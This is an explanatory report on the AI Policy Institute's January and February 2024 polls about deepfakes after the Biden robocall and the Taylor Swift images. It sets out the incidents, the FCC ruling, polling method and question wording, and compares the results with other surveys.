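# AI Policy Institute polls on deepfakes after the Taylor Swift images and the Biden robocall, January–February 2024

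## What happened in January 2024, and who polled voters about it?

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Deepfakes of President Joe Biden and the singer Taylor Swift made national news in the United States within a few days of each other in January 2024. The Biden deepfake was a telephone message in a copy of his voice, and the Swift deepfakes were sexually explicit pictures. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation of AI, polled 975 American voters on 26 and 27 January, after the Swift images, and 1,103 on 12 February, after the Biden call. Large majorities in both polls wanted legal limits on deepfakes and wanted AI companies held responsible for them.

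### The Biden robocall

New Hampshire held its presidential primary, the vote in which a party's supporters pick their candidate, on Tuesday 23 January. Biden was not on the Democratic ballot because he had moved South Carolina to the front of the party's calendar. His allies were asking voters to write in his name, as Swenson and Weissert reported in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* (2024).

On the evening of Sunday 21 January, thousands of likely Democratic voters in the state received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later investigated, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) contains the full script. A fake Biden voice called Republican tactics "a bunch of malarkey", a phrase Biden often uses, and then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election."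 This falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. The caller ID was also false. It showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the write-in campaign, and confused strangers called her during dinner that evening.

Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who got the fake Biden robocall, told Swenson and Weissert that she recognised his voice at once and at first assumed someone had taken his words out of context. She realised it was a scam because the message made no sense. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought the AI audio was fairly low quality.

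For a month, the public did not know who had ordered the Biden robocall. On 6 February the state attorney general announced, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), that investigators had traced the calls to Life Corporation, a Texas company, and to Walter Monk. He could not yet comment on whether anyone else was involved. On 23 February Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the audio for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

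Emails and texts that the FCC collected show how little effort the operation took. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, for a Sunday-night robocall to roughly 25,000 numbers. He emailed Carpenter a script at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two finished versions of the audio by 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls using Life Corporation's equipment. Kramer had chosen Sullivan's number from campaign finance filings because people answer local numbers and because she was involved in the write-in effort.

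Kramer was then working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running a long-shot campaign against Biden. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Phillips denied knowing about the scheme, and Kramer also said the campaign knew nothing. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI and prompt regulation. The FCC did not accept this and concluded that he had meant to keep people from voting. The penalties and trials came later.

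### How ElevenLabs came into it

On 25 January, the chief executive of Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, named ElevenLabs as the likely source of the robocall audio (Balasubramaniyan, 2024, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*). ElevenLabs is a start-up whose software copies voices.

Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, described Pindrop's method. Its researchers removed noise and silence, cut the remaining audio into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. ElevenLabs offered its own detector, but a phone line removes much of the information that such a tool needs. When Bloomberg's journalists ran the recording of the call through the detector, it gave a 2% chance that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. On Pindrop's cleaned-up copy, it gave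 an 84% match.

Murphy and colleagues also reported, citing an unnamed source, that ElevenLabs had traced the user and suspended the account. The company would not discuss the case but said it took misuse extremely seriously. Bloomberg Law published the story, *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024), on 26 January, the first day of AIPI's first poll.

The evidence that the robocall was made with ElevenLabs was decent but unofficial, and on 6 February the attorney general still could not confirm it. Carpenter later provided firmer proof by showing NBC News how he had made the recordings with ElevenLabs, which he claimed took about 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. This was after AIPI's second poll, which asked voters on 12 February whether ElevenLabs should be liable. At that time, the man who wrote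 the script and the man who made the audio were both still anonymous.

### The Swift images on X

On Wednesday 24 January, three days after the robocall, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X (formerly Twitter). X's rules already banned such images.

Reported view counts for the Swift images vary. One of the most prominent posts drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account, according to The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024). Reuters' *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread* gives 47 million views for one image, citing the New York Times. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives 27 million views in 19 hours. The reporters may have been looking at different posts, or at the same post at different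 times. A view is one showing of a post, not one person, so the number of people who saw the images is smaller than any of these figures by an unknown amount.

Removing one account did not stop the spread, because other users reposted the images. In some regions, X's trending list promoted the phrase "Taylor Swift AI". Researchers at the detection firm Reality Defender counted at least a couple of dozen distinct images, some of which reached Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024). Swift's fans reported accounts and flooded the hashtags with ordinary pictures of her. Reports differed on where the images came from, and one image was already online on 6 January.

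X then blocked searches for Swift's name. Its head of business operations, Joe Benarroch, called this "a temporary action" in a statement on Saturday 27 January, according to GigaLaw's *X Blocks Searches for Taylor Swift After Proliferation of Fake Graphic Images*. Users could get around the block by putting the name in quotation marks. X lifted the block on Monday evening, 29 January, the South China Morning Post reported, but the search term "Taylor Swift AI" still appeared to be blocked on Tuesday (Newsday, 2024).

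### What the FCC decided in February

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, before either incident. On 2 February 2024 the commissioners adopted a declaratory ruling, which is a statement of how an agency interprets existing law. They released it on 8 February, and it took effect immediately.

The relevant law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, forbids calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called, except in emergencies and for certain exempt calls. Congress never defined "artificial", but the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the term covers AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, because no person is speaking.

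Under that reading, a caller who uses an AI voice needs prior consent, in writing if the call is telemarketing. The message must state at the start who is responsible for it. If it advertises something, it must also offer a way to opt out of further calls. A business cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its AI is as good as a live agent.

The ruling falls well short of a ban. A caller who has consent and follows the other rules may use an AI voice, and the commissioners wrote that not all such calls are deceptive or annoying. The FCC (2024) made a broader claim in the headline of its news release, which said that it "makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal". In her statement attached to the ruling, chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel wrote that such calls are illegal unless callers have consent. A day later, the law firm Wiley also told its clients, in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach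 Over AI* (2024), that the calls remain legal subject to a range of restrictions. AIPI used the headline version in its *Poll* release on the February survey, describing the FCC's vote as one "to make the use of AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal".

The ruling also puts duties on whoever places the call and none on the company that made the voice tool, which was the subject of AIPI's liability questions. It has little to do with whether the message is true. The Act already covered the Biden message before the ruling, because the message was a recording and prerecorded voices were subject to the same terms. When the FCC acted against Kramer, it relied on a different statute, about faked caller ID.

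Rosenworcel's statement mentioned both Swift and fake calls from candidates, so by early February at least one senior regulator was treating the two incidents as one problem.

### The AI Policy Institute

AIPI was less than six months old. It had launched in August 2023 with *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, which announced both the organization and the results of a survey of 1,001 voters by the polling firm YouGov. Its founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, had co-founded Reserve, a financial services company for countries with high inflation, and had researched history, military theory and ways to reduce catastrophic risk.

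The institute worried mainly about catastrophe, including human extinction. Its standing description of itself, attached to both deepfake polls, was unusually frank about the purpose of its polling. In its *Poll* release on the January survey, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it meant to fill that role. It would use polls to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, an unusual conclusion for a pollster to commit to in advance.

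AIPI worries about extinction, but its own text suggests why it may have polled people about fake pornography. It wrote that AI was not yet a pressing political issue because the technology had so far had only moderate effects, and a widely discussed scandal makes the issue more pressing. Slingshot's *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, a case study by the consultancy that ran the launch and media strategy, describes pitching AIPI's polls to reporters as exclusives and building a "rapid-response strategy" to get its data into current news stories. A poll on the Swift images two days after they spread fits that plan well. AIPI was already interested in deepfakes before the scandal, however, and had asked about them in its July 2023 survey, according to its *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*. The February questionnaire also covered bioterrorism, which is much closer to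 the group's founding concern.

An advocacy group can run a sound poll, but it chooses when to poll, what to ask, and which figures to put at the top of the press release. AIPI now calls itself an "independent research organization", and Colson runs a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network.

### How an online poll works

Online polls usually draw on an opt-in web panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, rather than a random sample of the population. Such a pool never matches the electorate exactly, so pollsters use weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on chosen traits such as age or education. If a group makes up 10% of voters but only 5% of the sample, each of its members counts double. Pollsters then publish toplines, which list the questions and the overall percentage for each answer, and often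 crosstabs, which break the answers down by group, such as party or age. AIPI published toplines and crosstabs for each poll.

The margin of error is how far sampling chance alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most about 0.98/√*n*, or 3.1 percentage points for 975 people. AIPI reported ±4.4 points for January and ±4.6 for February, even though the February sample was larger. Weighting widens the margin because some people's answers count more than others', so heavier weighting in February could explain the larger margin. The margin does not cover errors from question wording or from who joins a panel.

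### The polls and the events, by date

AIPI ran its first poll while X was still struggling to contain the Swift images. It ran the second three weeks after the robocall and four days after the FCC released its ruling.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | FCC opens its inquiry into AI and robocalls |
| 21 January 2024 | Voice Broadcasting places 9,581 calls with the fake Biden message |
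| 23 January | New Hampshire votes |
| 24 January | Swift images spread on X |
| 25 January | Pindrop names ElevenLabs as the likely source of the Biden audio |
| 26 January | **AIPI's first poll begins**; Bloomberg reports that ElevenLabs has suspended an account |
| 27 January | **AIPI's first poll ends**; X makes its statement on the search block |
| 29 January | X restores searches for Swift |
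| 2 February | FCC adopts its ruling on AI voices |
| 6 February | New Hampshire names Life Corporation as the source of the calls |
| 8 February | FCC releases the ruling, which takes effect |
| 12 February | **AIPI's second poll** |
| 23 February | Carpenter says that he made the audio for Kramer |
| 26 February | Kramer accepts responsibility |

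## What did the two polls find?

Support for the measures in AIPI's two polls ranged from 66% for holding ElevenLabs liable for the Biden robocall to 91% for holding people who make sexual deepfakes liable. The January poll was about sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent. The February poll was mostly about deepfakes meant to influence how or whether people vote. AIPI paraphrased its questions in both releases, so the table follows those paraphrases.

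| Poll | Position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **26–27 January**, 975 voters, ±4.4 points | Make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes illegal | 84% | not given |
| | Require companies to restrict their models so that users cannot make sexual deepfakes | 86% | not given |
| | Hold individuals who make sexual deepfakes liable | 91% | not given |
| | Hold companies that create AI models for sexual deepfakes liable | 87% | not given |
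| | The Swift images increase my concern about AI | 84% | not given |
| **12 February**, 1,103 voters, ±4.6 points | Make it illegal to use deepfakes to try to influence elections | 75% | not given |
| | Approve of the FCC's vote on AI voices in robocalls | 81% | not given |
| | Hold companies liable if their models generate fake political content | 84% | 4% |
| | Hold developers liable when AI content serves scams and deceptive political tactics | 75% | not given |
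| | Pass a law making AI companies liable for political deepfakes made with their models | 70% | 13% |
| | Hold ElevenLabs liable for the New Hampshire call | 66% | 14% |

### Sexual deepfakes in January

The headline finding of the January release was that 84% of voters polled wanted to outlaw nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. A similar share, 86%, wanted a law requiring companies to restrict their models so that nobody could use them to make such images. Voters do not seem to have distinguished much between the two laws, although a ban punishes someone who has made an image, while the restriction puts a duty on AI companies before any user has done anything wrong.

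AIPI reported that 91% of voters supported holding individuals liable and 87% supported holding companies liable. If everyone answered both questions, at least 78% must have supported both, because the two figures add up to 178%. Most voters evidently did not think that holding users liable should excuse the company.

It is less clear which companies respondents had in mind. AIPI's phrase, "companies creating AI models for deepfake porn", could mean a firm selling an app that undresses people in photographs, or a firm whose general image generator somebody misuses. Few people would defend the app. The harder disputes over developer liability (a company's legal responsibility for harm that someone else does with its AI model) are about general-purpose models.

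The 84% who said the Swift images increased their concern about AI were answering an AIPI question that described the images as "created by 'Celeb Jihad'", a website known for fake nude pictures of celebrities. Reports at the time differed on where the images came from, but AIPI presented this origin as fact.

AIPI gave no party breakdown for any of these results. It also did not report what percentage were opposed, so the remaining 16% on the proposed ban could be opponents, people with no opinion, or both.

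### Election deepfakes in February

In the more detailed February release, three-quarters of voters wanted to outlaw using deepfakes to influence elections. Support barely differed by party, at 77% among Democrats and 74% among both Republicans and independents.

A law making AI companies liable for political deepfakes divided voters slightly more, with support from 74% of Democrats, 71% of Republicans and 63% of independents. The lower figure for independents may be real, but it comes from a small group. If independents were a third of the sample, their margin of error would be about ±8 points (4.6 × √3). The margin on a gap between two groups of that size would be about ±11 points, and the gap between independents and Democrats is 11 points.

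Approval of the FCC's vote rose with age. It was 81% overall, 86% among people aged 45 to 64, and 88% among those over 65. AIPI described the older groups as particularly vulnerable to robocall scams. It did not publish a figure for younger voters, but it must have been below 81%. If people over 45 made up 60% of the sample, approval among younger voters would be about 72%. If AIPI described the vote to respondents as it did in its release, they were approving a stricter rule than the FCC adopted.

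In the poll, 66% of respondents said that powerful AI models present a bioterrorism risk and that companies should test and contain them.

It seems odd that more voters would hold a company liable when its model generates fake political content (84%) than would outlaw using deepfakes to sway an election (75%). The January poll also found more support for liability, whether of individuals or companies, than for a ban. Perhaps many respondents associated "liable" with paying damages and "illegal" with prison. The election question, as AIPI described it, would also cover an obvious parody of a candidate, which some people who dislike deepfakes would still want to allow.

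### Individuals, companies and ElevenLabs

Support for holding companies responsible fell as AIPI's February questions went from the general principle to a new law and then to ElevenLabs. In response, 84% supported the principle and 4% opposed it. A law to put it into effect had 70% in favour and 13% against, more than triple the opposition to the principle. On liability for ElevenLabs, 66% were in favour and 14% against. The share who took neither side rose from 12% on the principle to 17% on the law and 20% on ElevenLabs.

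The four-point difference between the law and ElevenLabs questions could easily be due to chance. The drop from the general principle is too large to be chance, although the principle may have polled unusually well. AIPI also asked nearly the same thing in another question, whether developers should be liable when people use AI content for scams and deceptive political tactics, and support was 75%, nine points lower than for the general principle.

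Two-thirds support for holding ElevenLabs liable is high, given the reasons voters had to hesitate. Most had probably never heard of the company. Four days before the poll, Michigan Public (2024) still described its software as "believed to have made" the fake voice. Some respondents may also have thought that suspending the user's account was enough.

AIPI had found a similar drop in 2023. In a September survey of 1,118 voters, reported in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73% wanted AI companies held liable for harms from their technology and 11% did not. In December, AIPI asked 1,222 adults about people using a model from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, to make fake nonconsensual pornography of real people. In that poll, 53% would hold the company liable, while 26% said that only the individuals should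 be responsible. Support for liability was therefore 20 points lower for the named company than for AI companies in general in 2023, and 18 points lower in February 2024.

Both figures were also higher in February than in 2023, by 11 points for companies in general and 13 for the named company. The two scandals may not explain these increases, because AIPI had changed the questions. In September it asked about harm of any kind, and in February about fake political content. The polls also named different companies, which had different products and problems.

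The same caution applies to sexual deepfakes, where support for company liability rose from 53% in December to 87% six weeks later. The Swift images may have moved some people. But the December question apparently made respondents choose between blaming the company and blaming only the individuals. In January, respondents could blame both, and most did. The December question was also about a general-purpose model, while some January respondents may have pictured a company that sells a pornography tool.

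### Mismatches in AIPI's releases

AIPI's opening paragraphs do not always match the results it listed below them. In the most serious case, the first paragraph of the February release, AIPI wrote that "more than 80% of voters" would hold ElevenLabs liable for the Biden robocall and that the "identical share" supported the FCC's vote. In the results, AIPI listed 66% for holding ElevenLabs liable and 81% for supporting the FCC's vote.

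Whoever drafted the opening most likely attached the 84% result for companies in general to ElevenLabs by mistake. The error makes the poll's main message look stronger. It raises support for acting against a real company from two-thirds to more than four-fifths, and it hides that support was lower for the actual case than for the general principle. The 66% figure is safer to use because AIPI reported it alongside an opposing figure in a list of individual results.

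The headline was also imprecise in reporting support for liability for "Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes". Someone using ElevenLabs' software, not the company itself, produced the Biden message. The questions AIPI listed were about companies whose models other people use, and holding those companies liable is more contentious than holding a company liable for deepfakes it makes itself.

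In January, AIPI opened by reporting that the public supports outlawing "individuals and companies from creating AI-generated pornography by a 4:1 margin". That ratio is inconsistent with both the 84% result and the 86% result for restricting models, because a 4:1 split is impossible with more than 80% in favour. With 84% in favour, the ratio would be at least 5.25 to 1.

The 4:1 figure may come from a question that AIPI left out of its list. The opening sentence does not contain the word "nonconsensual", and a ban on all AI-generated pornography would cover images of imaginary people and of people who had consented. Such a broad ban would probably be less popular than one limited to nonconsensual images. Alternatively, AIPI may have calculated the ratio differently, perhaps by counting only people with strong opinions.

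AIPI's account of the February poll has a smaller inconsistency, on whether a company should be liable if its model helps someone create a virus. AIPI reported that 67% would hold the company liable, but it described the 13% who disagreed in two ways. In the opening, it says they think only the individual should be liable, and in the list, it says they think the company should not be. Someone who thinks nobody should be liable would fit the second description but not the first.

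The toplines and crosstabs should settle these points, but searches did not find them for either poll. AIPI's toplines for a survey of 1,053 people on 3 May give the full text of every question and the percentage for each answer, including "don't know" where that was an option, with separate columns for Democrats, independents and Republicans. A similar document for the January poll would show whether it included a separate question about all AI-generated pornography.

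### AIPI's polls before and after

Most voters already wanted more regulation of AI before either deepfake made the news. On 15 January, six days before the Biden robocall, AIPI surveyed 1,021 voters in an omnibus, a poll that bundles questions on many subjects. The margin of error was ±5.1 points. AIPI's *New Poll* reported that 77% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and 23% wanted it to do less. When asked to choose between two candidates, 76% preferred one who supported regulating AI because of its risks to one who favoured a hands-off approach because of its economic benefits.

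Both pairs of figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one of two answers. That makes the majorities look firmer than those in February, when some people could decline to support or oppose a measure.

*Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a set of slides by the communications firm Seven Letter, contains further results from the omnibus. More regulation again had support across the parties, from 82% of Democrats and 75% each of Republicans and independents. In the omnibus question closest to the later ones on liability, 63% supported legislation to "establish a liability regime for consumer fraud committed using AI". This was slightly below the 70% who supported the February proposal on political deepfakes, but the two questions concern different harms, and the slides do not specify whether the AI company or the fraudster would be liable.

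Voters already wanted rules on deepfakes before the two scandals. A separate release with the same heading, AIPI's *New Poll*, found that on 1 January, 82% of 1,264 voters wanted Congress to consider a policy on realistic AI-generated images, and 71% wanted political advertisements to disclose and watermark AI content. The scandals may have increased this demand, but AIPI did not publish results for the same deepfake question from before and after them, so the published results do not show whether it changed.

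AIPI returned to the subject on 25 and 26 March with a poll of 1,114 people and a margin of error of ±5.1 points. This time it asked about belief. Respondents imagined that a damaging recording of someone had come out and that the person denied it was real, and then said whether they would be more likely to think it was real or made with AI. AIPI's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* has the results:

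| Imagined recording | Would think it was AI | Would think it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Video of Taylor Swift calling her fans "gullible idiots" | 76% | 24% |
| Audio of Joe Biden accepting a bribe | 65% | 35% |
| Audio of a little-known moderate politician accepting a bribe | 62% | 38% |
| Audio of Donald Trump accepting a bribe | 58% | 42% |

Two months of news about fake Swift pictures may have helped her, but her scenario also involved a video of her insulting her fans, while the others involved audio of a politician taking a bribe. The three politicians are easier to compare, and their results are fairly close. Even the unknown politician, who was not an obvious target for a deepfake, would get the benefit of the doubt from 62%. This suggests a danger that the earlier polls did not cover. A politician who really had taken a bribe could call the evidence fake, and most voters say they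 would lean towards believing that claim.

AIPI oversold this part of the poll too. Its subheading presented the questions as a test of whether people believe deepfakes "Even When Told They Aren't Real". By AIPI's own description, the questions were about hypothetical recordings that might have been genuine, and only the person accused said they were fake.

The March poll also asked about "dual-use" models, which have both a valuable and a harmful application. For a model that could make riveting films but also fake videos smearing public figures, 53% said nobody should ever develop it, 40% preferred slow and regulated development, and 7% would leave private companies free to build it. Voters were more lenient about a medical research model that could also help create biological weapons. Only 33% said nobody should ever develop it, presumably because they thought longer and healthier lives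 were worth more risk than better films.

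## How far can the numbers be trusted, given the sample and the wording?

Sampling error is far too small to overturn the majorities for legal limits and liability in AIPI's January and February 2024 polls. Wording is a bigger worry, especially for developer liability. Other pollsters also found large majorities for laws against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, including one that showed respondents an argument against a ban before asking. Pollsters have tested support for developer liability much less, and when they asked Californians about a bill to regulate AI developers, support ranged from 28% to 62% depending on the question.

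### What the margin of error implies

AIPI's stated margin of error for January is 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for a simple random sample of the same size. If AIPI calculated it in the usual way, the difference comes from weighting. Pollsters express this loss of precision as a "design effect", *d*. For *n* respondents, the margin is 0.98 × √(*d*/*n*), and a simple random sample of *n*/*d* people would be equally precise.

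In YouGov's *Immigration and Tourism Changes*, for example, the 1,129 respondents had an average weight of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.909. The usual approximation for the design effect, *d*, is then 1 + 0.909², or 1.83, which gives the 3.9-point margin of error that YouGov published.

After weighting, the two polls were about as precise as random samples of 500 people in January and 450 in February, since AIPI's margins of error of 4.4 and 4.6 points give (0.98/0.044)² ≈ 496 and (0.98/0.046)² ≈ 454. The design effects are about 2.0 and 2.4, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults. AIPI's raw samples probably needed more correction than most.

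The polls are still precise enough to support the main results. Of the deepfake measures in the January and February polls, holding ElevenLabs liable had the least support, at 66%. Sampling error would have to be 16 points, more than three times the stated margin, to eliminate that majority.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, but nobody knows how likely a given voter was to join an opt-in web panel. Weighting can correct the share of graduates in the sample, but graduates who take online surveys may still differ from those who don't. For instance, if panel members spend more time on social media than other voters, they may have seen more of the Swift story.

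Careless respondents who click "support" on everything to finish quickly also inflate the measured support for every proposal. Question order and survey timing can affect results too, as the Public Policy Institute of California warns in *Californians and Their Government* (2024).

AIPI did not explain in either deepfake release how it recruited or weighted the sample. Its toplines from other dates describe samples from web panels and show which traits it usually weighted by. The most recent are *Generic Toplines* (2026) and *AI Toplines* (2026).

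| AIPI poll | Respondents | Margin | Equivalent random sample | Weighted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 January 2024 | 975 | ±4.4 | about 500 | not in the release |
| 12 February 2024 | 1,103 | ±4.6 | about 450 | not in the release |
| 3 May (no year given) | 1,053 | ±4.9 | 400 | education, gender, race, survey engagement, 2020 election results |
| 19–21 January 2025 | 1,228 | ±3.5 | about 780 | education, age, gender, race, 2020 election results |
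| 17–21 January 2026 | 2,830 | ±2.4 | about 1,670 | gender, race, education, 2024 presidential vote, birth year, attention checks |
| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | about 540 | gender, race, education, 2024 presidential vote, age, attention checks |

Age is missing from the May list. If AIPI also left it out in early 2024, the sample may have been older or younger than the electorate. This would most affect approval of the FCC's vote, which rose with age, but the effect would still be small. For example, if 87% of people over 45 and 72% of younger people approved, cutting the over-45s from 60% of the sample to 50% would lower overall approval from 81% to 79.5%.

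### How AIPI usually words its questions

The answer options AIPI offers can make a large difference to its results. In the 3 May survey, AIPI asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83% chose slower. Earlier in the same survey, only 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Stopping AI is more drastic than slowing it, which explains part of the gap. But people who were happy with the current pace had no suitable answer to the faster-or-slower question.

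Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. In January 2025, when AIPI asked respondents to choose between a temporary ban on building AI systems larger than existing ones and no regulation of the systems themselves, 48% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 20% chose the ban.

Many of AIPI's questions do, however, summarise what both supporters and critics of a policy argue. The January 2025 survey asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies with and without such arguments. Without them, 68% supported the standards and 9% opposed them. The majority shrank only slightly when the question included a short argument for each side, with 64% agreeing with the supporters and 15% with the critics. However, the same people answered both questions, one after the other, so some may have stuck to their first answer.

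### The wording of the deepfake questions

Only AIPI's paraphrases of the questions are available for the two deepfake polls, so it is unclear whether the full questions included arguments or a "not sure" option. The paraphrases themselves raise some concerns.

The timing of the January poll probably affected its finding that 84% of voters said the Swift images increased their concern about AI. Respondents were answering in the middle of the scandal, and saying it increased their concern was an easy way to condemn it. There is little sign of a lasting change in opinion. Pew Research Center (2025) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 52% in summer 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. People who were already concerned could have become more so without changing their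 answer to Pew, but a lasting increase in concern among 84% of voters should have had some visible effect on these figures.

News coverage may also have shaped how worried people were about election deepfakes. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) found in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* that people who consumed more news, particularly on television, tended to worry more about AI misinformation in the 2024 election. This is a correlation, and worried people may also seek out more news.

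AIPI's statement that "Celeb Jihad" created the Swift images was probably wrong. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cited a report from that same week by the news site 404 Media, which said the images had reached X from a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, named the Telegram channel and the message board 4chan as the sources, and reported that people in the channel were using Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, later traced the images to a 4chan forum where users had made a game of getting past the filters meant to stop AI pornography, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. Celeb Jihad may have hosted some of the images without having created them.

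The name "Celeb Jihad" could have raised the percentages, since "jihad" makes many Americans think of terrorism. It also gave respondents a misleading picture of who was involved. A notorious pornography site is easier to condemn than a mainstream company whose free tool people misused. The name appears only in AIPI's paraphrase of the question about concern, so it may not have affected answers to the questions about laws. But if AIPI asked the concern question first, respondents could have been thinking of Celeb Jihad when 87% of them said that companies creating models for deepfake pornography should be liable.

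In February, AIPI described the FCC as having voted to make AI voices in robocalls illegal, which overstated what the agency had done. The mistake was common. Michigan Public described the ruling in much the same way on the day the FCC released it, so many respondents had probably already heard this version. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that federal law still allows political robocalls to landlines without prior consent, even with a cloned voice. Americans over 65 are more likely than younger people to use landlines. They were also the age group most in favour of the vote, at 88%, and some may have thought it protected them more than it did.

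AIPI's paraphrases of its liability questions do not mention any drawbacks of liability. A company that has to pay for its users' deepfakes might raise its prices, block legitimate uses such as parody, or stop sharing its models openly. If the full questions also left out these drawbacks, respondents were judging whether a company should be held responsible for harm without being asked whether they would accept the drawbacks in return.

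### Other polls on sexual deepfakes

Three other organisations asked about sexual deepfakes in 2024, and their results mostly support AIPI's.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, January | Make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes illegal | 84% | not given |
| Data for Progress, January–February | Let people sue whoever made a sexually explicit deepfake of them | at least 85% in each party group | not given |
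| University of Maryland, February | Ban publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | 86% | 14% |
| Tech Policy Press/YouGov, September | Make platforms remove "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" once reported | 77% | 5% |
| Tech Policy Press/YouGov, September | Make platforms remove "sexually explicit digital forgeries" once reported | 87% | under 5% |
| Tech Policy Press/YouGov, September | Criminal penalties for people who create or share such images | 56% | 15% |

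The University of Maryland survey is the most useful check on AIPI because it gave respondents reasons to oppose the proposals. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) reports the survey, which covered 3,610 registered voters between 16 and 23 February for the university's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and rated arguments for and against it before giving their final answer. Experts on both sides of the debate reviewed the text. The researchers asked a random two-thirds of the sample, about 2,400 people, some of the questions, including the one on sexual deepfakes.

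The argument against the ban on sharing sexual deepfakes was that they are like lewd drawings of celebrities, which the law protects as free speech, and that the government should not police the images people make public. According to the Program for Public Consultation's (2024) questionnaire, 41% found this convincing, while 91% found the argument for the ban convincing. Many people evidently saw some merit in the objection and supported the ban anyway. The proposal exempted deepfakes that people make for their own use and never share, so it was narrower than AIPI's.

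Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, ran two surveys in the same weeks, one of 1,231 likely voters from 31 January to 1 February and one of 1,225 from 2 to 5 February. *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Fairclough and Blank, describes the DEFIANCE Act, a Senate bill that would let the person in a sexual deepfake sue its creator.

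The news site Tech Policy Press commissioned YouGov to survey 1,136 voters from 11 to 13 September 2024, and varied the name for the images. Kaylee Williams (2024) reported in *Vast Majority of US Voters Agree Individuals and Platforms Should be Held Accountable* that replacing "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" with "sexually explicit digital forgeries" raised support for mandatory removal by ten points. The unsure share fell from 19% to 9% and opposition barely changed, so the clearer term seems to have helped people decide without winning over many opponents.

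Support for criminal penalties was unusually low at 56%, but nearly a third of respondents were unsure, and the 15% who said no is close to the 14% who opposed Maryland's ban. Almost everyone in the Maryland survey chose a side, apparently because it had no "not sure" option, and this alone could account for much of the difference in support. The YouGov question also covered people who create such images without sharing them, and it used the less popular term. Even so, support for making sexual deepfakes illegal does not show that the same share of voters wants prison sentences for them.

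These pollsters generally stated smaller margins than AIPI, but their polls were not necessarily much more precise. Data for Progress gave ±3 points for samples that would have a margin of 2.8 points if they were simple random samples, so its figure allows little for the effect of weighting. Maryland and Data for Progress also used web panels, and YouGov runs an opt-in panel. Agreement between them is good evidence that AIPI's wording did not create the majority, but it cannot rule out a bias that such panels share.

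### Other polls on election deepfakes

Maryland also tested a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and 84% supported it after reading arguments for and against it. AIPI's February poll, in which 75% wanted to outlaw using deepfakes to influence elections, does not look inflated by comparison. The ban Maryland tested was narrower, covering only advertisements by campaigns and political action committees, and nearly all respondents took a position on it.

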